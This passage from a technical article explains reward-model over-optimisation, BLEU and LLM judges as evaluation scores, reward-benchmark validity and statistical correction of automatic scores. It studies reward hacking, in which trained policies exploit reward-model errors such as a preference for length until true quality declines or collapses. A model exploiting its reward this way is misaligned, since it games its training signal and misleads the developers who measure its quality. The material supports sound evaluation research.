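- reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how quickly the responses improve at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. This β is unrelated to the penalty strength above.

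With best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that value, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples, and fall to zero at 16, which takes about 24 million. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to N = 60,000.

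Larger reward models and more training comparisons allowed more improvement before the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of any size were barely better than guessing. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but peaked at almost the same distance.

In these experiments, a KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. The penalty worked much like stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

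Gao and colleagues attribute the slower initial gains mainly to random error in the reward model, and the eventual decline mainly to responses unlike those it was trained on. Length could cause such a decline. If longer responses were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model might keep scoring longer responses higher well after the extra length had stopped being useful.

They also used their formula to estimate the value of fresh labels. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gain would rise by β × d × log k. Going from one stage to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage.

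Using the gold model makes these measurements cheaper but less informative about people. It always gives the same response the same score, whereas people disagree. It was also built on the same kind of language model as the reward models under test, so the two may share mistakes that people would notice. In that case, the true decline would start before the gold score falls. The experiment also can't detect responses that look good to the labelers whose judgments trained the gold model without being good.

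Training a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, also leads to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 rather than people as the judge. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

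### Averaging several reward models

If reward models trained on the same comparisons make different mistakes, combining them should leave fewer mistakes for a policy to exploit. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, tested this on the Reddit summaries. They trained up to ten reward models from the same pretrained language model, varying the data order, training settings and exact starting point. They then averaged the models' parameters into a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals.

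Averaging models' parameters should suppress quirks that only a few training runs learned more than averaging their scores does. In a simplified model that Ramé and colleagues analysed, a feature that a training run learns with probability p has a weight proportional to p when scores are averaged and to p² when parameters are. With parameter averaging, a feature learned in 90% of runs has a weight of 0.81, while one learned in 20% of runs has a weight of 0.04. When the researchers deliberately swapped a quarter of the training labels, the model with averaged parameters reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than averaged scores did.

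In reinforcement learning, policies trained on a single reward model improved and then collapsed, as measured by a larger reward model not used in training. Averaging more models delayed the collapse. A policy trained on an average of six reward models beat one trained on the best single model in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging ten delayed the collapse further but did not produce a better policy, possibly because the four additional models were less accurate.

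Training against the average of even two reward models gave better policies than training against the best single model over much of the training, although averaging two changed accuracy on pairs by less than one percentage point. Reward models with nearly the same accuracy on pairs can therefore differ a good deal as training targets.

People did not judge any of these summaries. A large language model labelled the training comparisons and also picked the winners behind the 79.4% win rate, so the result shows that averaging helps a policy score well with that model. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the reward models share, such as a reliance on length, which is the example Ramé and colleagues give.

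### How far the training comparisons can carry a policy

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of training data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed.

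Their argument assumes that the quality of each possible response is drawn at random from a normal distribution. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest, so the best a policy can do is pick the best response among those compared. The expected quality of the best of n draws grows only about as fast as the square root of log n. A separate argument limits the gain to a multiple of the square root of K, because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best responses.

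Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on chatbot prompts, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain, for reward models of three sizes and for both accurate and noisy labels.

According to the formula, ten times as many comparisons justify increasing the KL divergence by only about 2.3, or drawing about ten times as many samples in best-of-N. If the same rule holds for summaries, collecting twice as many comparisons as Stiennon and colleagues did would raise the achievable gain by only a few percent.

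## Using automatic scores in place of human ratings of open-ended text

Word overlap can predict people's choices between chatbot answers fairly well if a strong language model writes the reference answers. In a 2025 test on 889 pairs of answers, the overlap score BLEU matched people's choices on 74% of pairs, compared with 77% to 78% for two reward models. Reward models and LLM judges do well on benchmarks with right and wrong answers, but much less well on ordinary human preferences. Their benchmark accuracy also poorly predicts how good a policy will be after training on them. An automatic score can still reduce the number of human ratings an evaluation needs, but only modestly at the correlations found for news summaries.

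### Why overlap should fail on open-ended text

Good summaries of the same article share names, numbers and events because they have to stay close to the source, but good answers to an open question, or good poems about the sea, may share almost nothing. For example, one benchmark for reward models includes the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. If the reference is "red", the answer "green" gets the same ROUGE score as a wrong answer because it has no words in common with the reference.

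Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, list further objections. A single reference may not show how to balance helpfulness, harmlessness and accuracy. Good references for complex tasks can cost more than human comparisons, and a policy can easily exploit word matching. The paper also cites studies in which BLEU and similar scores tracked human judgement poorly in translation, summarisation, programming and question answering. In earlier attempts to train models on BLEU, training was unstable and the text got worse.

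### BLEU with references from strong models

Chang and colleagues nevertheless tested BLEU on answers to general instructions. BLEU combines two quantities:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the answer's words that match the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the corresponding shares for sequences of two, three and four words. The brevity penalty is 1 if the answer is longer than the reference and e^(1 − reference length ÷ answer length) otherwise. If there are several references, a sequence can match any of them.

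The pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Chang and colleagues left out ties and very short or very long texts. The dataset has no reference answers, so they had nine language models write some. The table shows how often each score agreed with the user's choice.

| Score | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Reward model, 27B | 77.6% |
| Reward model, 8B | 76.7% |
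| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| Length | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |

With 889 pairs, each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. BLEU with five references is clearly better than length and not clearly worse than the reward models. It beats length by 9.1 points, about three quarters of the larger reward model's 12.5-point lead. The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for that reward model instead of 77.6%, which would put that model closer to BLEU.

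ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU when the reference came from Claude. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score, after putting both on a common scale, gave higher agreement than either alone, so the two scores seem to measure partly different things.

### Whether the fault lay in overlap or in the references

BLEU's agreement with human preferences rose from 60.9% to over 72% on the same pairs when only the model that wrote the reference changed. Much of the weakness of overlap scores can therefore come from the references. Adding more references helped less, with five raising agreement by at most about two points over the best single one.

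The length of a reference matters as well as its quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but its references were about 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Chang and colleagues suspect that the many unmatched words in a long reference hide the useful matches. The brevity penalty probably adds to the problem. Making an answer 10% longer raises the penalty factor by about half when the reference is 4.5 times as long as the answer, but by only 16% when it is 1.6 times as long. A very long reference therefore makes BLEU more likely to score the longer answer higher simply because it is longer.

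BLEU did much better here than ROUGE did on Reddit summaries, where ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57% of pairs, and better references do not fully explain the difference. Both summaries in a Reddit pair came from the same policy, while the two answers in a Chatbot Arena pair normally come from different models and can differ widely in quality. Length also predicted users' choices better than it had predicted labelers' choices on Reddit, which suggests that the Chatbot Arena pairs were easier to judge with any crude score.

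Overlap metrics have limits even with a better reference. In a larger sample of about 18,000 pairs, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where two correct solutions can look quite different.

The references also had an unusual advantage, because most of the models that wrote them were much newer and stronger than the ones that wrote the answers, which users had compared by 2023. Making an answer more like the reference therefore usually improved it, as it does with a weak summariser's summaries. A laboratory testing its strongest model has no better model to write the references, so BLEU could fail there as ROUGE did on the human-feedback model's summaries. The study did not test that case. A developer who has a stronger model could also simply ask it which answer is better, but Chang and colleagues' agreement test does not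 compare BLEU with that method.

One study trained three small models by reinforcement learning, using either BLEU or the 8B reward model as the reward. The training prompts were the 5,000 on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. The table gives the trained models' average scores on four sets of instructions, as judged by another language model.

| Starting model | Before training | Imitating references | BLEU as reward | Reward model |
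|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU achieved 89% of the reward model's gain on the larger Qwen model but only 61% on the smaller one. On Llama, it did slightly better than the reward model, although plain imitation did better than either. Training lasted one pass through the 5,000 prompts, so the experiment does not show whether BLEU would still work under much heavier optimisation.

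Two co-authors who had not helped set up the task also compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model, without knowing which answers came from training with BLEU and which from training with the reward model. One judged the BLEU-trained answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. Chang and colleagues conclude that people found the two models equally good, but these rates count every tie in BLEU's favour. If the models were equally good and a fifth of the pairs were ties, the expected rate would be 60%, so the second person may have slightly preferred the answers trained with the reward model. The sample is too small to confirm or rule out a modest difference.

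### General reward models on current benchmarks

Developers now often choose a ready-made reward model from a public ranking. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the main benchmarks behind such rankings. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and about 70% are questions from real users that earlier benchmarks had not used. In five areas, a reward model scores four answers to each prompt, only one of which is right, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The sixth area contains questions with several right answers, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

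Choosing among four answers is harder than choosing between two. If its errors were independent, a model that ordered 90% of pairs correctly would pick the right answer from four 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. Leading models scored about 20 points lower with four answers than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs. The table gives some of the best results as of mid-2025.

| Scorer | Average | Factual accuracy | Precise instructions | Mathematics |
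|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B reward model) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (LLM judge) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 (LLM judge) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 |
| AllenAI reward model (70B) | 76.1 | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 |

On Malik and colleagues' benchmark, a reward model with 8 billion parameters had a higher average score than much larger general models, though Gemini did much better than it on mathematics. The benchmark's "precise instructions" tasks set requirements that a program can check, such as answering without the letter "u". Malik and colleagues chose tasks with right answers partly because human preferences are subjective. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well a model predicts people's choices between two acceptable answers.

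Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, tested newer LLM judges on RewardBench 2 and on two collections of human preferences, HelpSteer3 and one from PPE, a benchmark introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). They split each RewardBench 2 question into pairs and left out the questions with several right answers, so their RewardBench 2 scores can't be compared with those in the previous table. Random guessing would score 50% on all three.

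| Judge | RewardBench 2, as pairs | HelpSteer3 | PPE human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 93.1 | 79.9 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 92.6 | 76.0 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.0 | 78.1 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.1 | 78.4 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 85.3 | 72.8 | 60.4 |

Judges that were right on more than 90% of the RewardBench 2 pairs agreed with people on only 63% to 70% of the PPE pairs. Gemini 3 Pro did better than its predecessor on RewardBench 2 but seven points worse on PPE. Some of the mismatch between judges and people must come from people disagreeing with each other, which no judge can predict. It is impossible to say how much without knowing how often two people would have chosen the same answer.

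### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts usefulness

The answer depends on how a developer uses the reward model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven test sets. The models' scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers chosen. Most of the test sets consist of questions with correct answers, so the result mainly concerns picking correct responses.

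For reinforcement learning, the benchmark was much less informative. Malik and colleagues trained one policy on each of 17 reward models. Very poor reward models gave poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave policies of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped. These had started from a different language model than the policy, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own policy instead of using the finished model.

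Other groups report similar problems. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a 7B reward model led a policy to write increasingly long answers, while a 72B one kept their length stable. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models serve individual users' preferences, claims that its scores correlate significantly better with the quality of the resulting policies than other benchmarks' scores do.

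Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted improvement even worse than accuracy on examples from the language model's own training prompts. The main tests used another reward model in place of human judgement, so they measure how well one reward model's accuracy predicts improvement as scored by another.

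Their explanation is that some errors do no harm in training and a few even help. In the simplest version of their analysis, the policy's inclination towards an answer changes at this rate:

rate of change = probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

Suppose that a policy writes a poor answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 50% and an excellent one 1%, and that a perfect reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. The average score is 0.26. Training pushes the policy toward each answer at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average. That rate is 0.50 × 0.24, or 0.12, for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.74, or 0.007, for the excellent one. The push toward the mediocre answer is therefore about 16 times as strong, and the policy can get stuck there. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to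 0.01, the mediocre answer's rate becomes slightly negative, and only the excellent answer gains.

An accuracy test would count that helpful error against the reward model. It would also count mistakes about answers the policy almost never writes, though these mistakes have little effect. Shang and colleagues proposed a measure that ignores errors in which the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but still not well.

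Lai and colleagues trained the same policy separately with two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing. The reward models had nearly identical accuracy on all three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, for example), but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability while the other's results collapsed.

Across all the reward models tested, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's results. Much of that weakness seems to come from one reward model whose policy collapsed. For the other six, whose results the paper lists separately, the correlation works out to 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the benchmark. Six models are too few for a reliable estimate, but the pattern suggests that accuracy can separate ordinary reward models fairly well without identifying one that a policy will learn to exploit.

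### Two biases of LLM judges

LLM judges are now the main alternative to both ROUGE and trained reward models. On some news datasets, they track human ratings of summaries much better than ROUGE does. They also have their own biases, which two recent studies measured on summaries.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, asked whether model judges treat human and machine summaries alike. They used the 562 articles from CNN/DM and WikiSum (a collection of how-to articles) that had a human summary of 95 to 105 words. Five language models wrote summaries of about 100 words, so that length would matter less. Nine judges, most with 1 to 12 billion parameters, then chose between the human and the machine summary.

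Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Fang and colleagues recorded a preference if the judge chose the same summary both times, and a tie otherwise. They measured the overlap between the two summaries by averaging two BLEU and two ROUGE scores. Few machine summaries scored above 0.55, so they also had models rephrase human summaries while keeping the long phrases. In all, they collected more than 94,000 judgements.

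The judges rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap. All but the smallest chose the machine summary more often as overlap fell. One 7B judge chose it less than 25% of the time when overlap was above 0.5. When the summaries were very similar, judges tended to choose by position. Larger models more often chose the second summary, and smaller ones the first.

Fang and colleagues call this pattern a bias, but they report no human ratings of the pairs, and the machine summaries may often have been better. CNN/DM highlights are poor references, and in other studies people often rated language models' summaries at least as highly as human ones. Even an unbiased judge's preferences would have some link with overlap, because a judge has no reason to prefer either of two nearly identical summaries. Any preference, justified or not, becomes more visible as the texts diverge. The results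 show that a judge's preferences between human and machine writing need to be checked against people's, especially when the wording differs a lot.

The second bias affects judges that give ratings. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) asked judges to rate the coherence of *SummEval* summaries on four scales: 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. Each scale has five points, so changing the scale should make no difference. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings.

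| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B), corrected | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Changing only the rating scale moved Llama's correlation from 0.26 to 0.43, well beyond the margin of error of about 0.03. No scale was best for every judge, so a comparison of two judges on one scale could come out differently on another. On the scale from 2 to 6, Llama models gave most summaries a 4, while the smaller Qwen models tended to give a 2.

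Models from the same family tend to be biased towards the same numbers, and Fujinuma used this to correct the ratings. For each possible rating, the method takes the log probability under the large judge and subtracts a multiple of the log probability under a small model from the same family. This removes the advantage of numbers to which both models assign high probability regardless of the summary. With a 3B model as the small one, the correction raised the 14B judge's average correlation from 0.39 to 0.44, as the last row of the table shows. Fujinuma tested only models of up to 14 billion parameters, so larger judges may be less sensitive to the rating scale.

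### Why a training score is not independent evidence

Developers sometimes report that a policy's reward rose during training. This shows that training successfully optimised the reward, but it doesn't show that the text improved. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, the reward rose steadily for both policies, including the one whose test results collapsed.

Training a policy against a reward model, like best-of-N selection, raises the score partly by improving the summaries and partly by favouring ones the reward model overrates. The reward model's score cannot separate the two effects. Testing on new prompts does not solve the problem, because the reward model makes the same kinds of error on them.

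A second scorer helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first scorer's. In the earlier example of choosing the best of 64 summaries with a fairly good score, the chosen summary's quality and the score's error both averaged 1.7. If a second scorer had errors of the same size that correlated at 0.5 with the first scorer's, it would overestimate the quality by about half as much, giving an average score of 2.5. It would measure the true gain, on average, only if the two scorers' errors were unrelated.

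Two scorers are likely to make related errors if they learned from the same comparisons, started from the same language model or share a preference, such as for longer text. Fujinuma cites evidence that language models favour their own output and that of models from the same family. A policy trained on one model's judgements may therefore get an inflated rating from other models in that family.

The same problem can affect the evaluation of judges. Lai and colleagues proposed checking whether a judge chose the better answer for the right reason. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons for every pair and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. It was also one of the judges, and it had the best results. It rejected the reasoning behind 2% to 6% of its own correct choices and 3% to 12% of those made by GPT-5 with reasoning turned on. Gemini had an advantage because its reasons were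 compared with reference reasons it had written itself. It may still have reasoned best, and the researchers checked its decisions against human annotators.

### Using a score to save human labels

An imperfect score can still make human evaluation cheaper if people measure its error on a sample. Suppose a developer wants the average human rating of 10,000 answers from one system. An automatic score on the same scale averages 0.60 over all 10,000. People rate 200 randomly chosen answers, and their ratings average 0.50, while the automatic score averages 0.62 on the same 200. The score is therefore 0.12 too high on the sample, and subtracting 0.12 from 0.60 gives a corrected estimate of 0.48 for all 10,000.

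The correction removes the score's average error even if the score is poor. Whether it saves any labels depends on the correlation between score and ratings. A weight, b, makes the best use of that correlation:

corrected average = average rating in the sample + b × (average score of all answers − average score in the sample)

If the sample contains unusually good answers, its scores will tend to be high too, and the last term lowers the estimate to compensate. The example above used b = 1. Statisticians call the score a control variate. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) examines the use of automatic language metrics as control variates and is the source of the news ratings that Böhm and colleagues used. Prediction-powered inference, a newer group of statistical methods, builds on the same idea.

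Let r be the Pearson correlation between score and rating. The best weight is r times the standard deviation of the ratings, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. With that weight, the variance of the estimate is (1 − r²) times the variance with ratings alone, so the fraction of ratings saved is r². We calculated the savings below from the correlations that Böhm and colleagues measured.

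| Score | r | Saving | Rated summaries needed instead of 1,000 | The same with b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.304 | 9% | 908 | 1,392 |
| Learned reward | 0.531 | 28% | 718 | 938 |

The last column assumes that scores and ratings have the same standard deviation. Correcting the estimate without a weight then multiplies its variance by 2 × (1 − r), which makes the estimate worse unless r is above 0.5. With ROUGE-1, a developer who used no weight would need 39% more ratings than one who ignored ROUGE. Even with the best weight, r must reach 0.71 to halve the number of ratings needed.

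These savings are ideal values, and they depend on several assumptions:

- The developer scores far more outputs than people rate, and scoring costs almost nothing. If people rate a fifth of the outputs, the learned reward reduces the variance by 23% instead of 28%.
- People rate a random sample. If they rate only the answers that look interesting, the measured error may not apply to the rest.
- The sample is large enough to estimate the weight well.
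- The correlation holds across one system's outputs for different texts. Böhm and colleagues measured it on summaries from four systems and human writers. A reward model that learned only from comparisons within a text may do worse across texts.
- Each rating is as reliable as theirs, which averaged five workers. Single ratings are noisier, which would lower both the correlation and the saving.

Comparing two systems requires human ratings of outputs from both, because the score's error can differ between them, as it did when ROUGE favoured summarisers trained to write like news highlights. A correction measured on one system would then be wrong for the other. If both systems answer the same prompts, the developer can apply the method to the differences between their ratings. The relevant r is then the correlation between differences in score and differences in rating, which may be much lower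 if the systems are similar in quality.

### Checking a score before relying on it

The results on summaries and chatbot answers suggest four checks for anyone who wants to use a score in place of people:

1. **Collect new human choices on outputs from the systems under comparison.** Accuracy on a public benchmark or on an older policy's outputs is not enough. ROUGE's small lead over guessing on Reddit summaries disappeared when the summariser improved. The people should not see the score, and none of these labels should go into training the scorer.
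2. **Compare the score with length.** On news summaries, an agreement rate of 65% would have been only slightly better than always picking the longer summary. Pairs on which the score and length disagree are the most informative, because they show whether the score adds anything.
3. **Have a second person judge some of the same pairs.** An agreement rate of 65% is good if two people agree on 65% of pairs and poor if they agree on 85%. With 300 such pairs, an agreement rate near 70% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, less than half the 5.9 for the human-feedback model's Reddit summaries.
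4. **Report the results separately for each system.** For pairs from a single system, the agreement rate shows whether the score can pick that system's better outputs. For ratings, the average difference between score and human rating shows whether the score favours one system. If it overrates one system by 0.3 points more than the other, a lead of 0.2 points for that system is really a deficit of 0.1.
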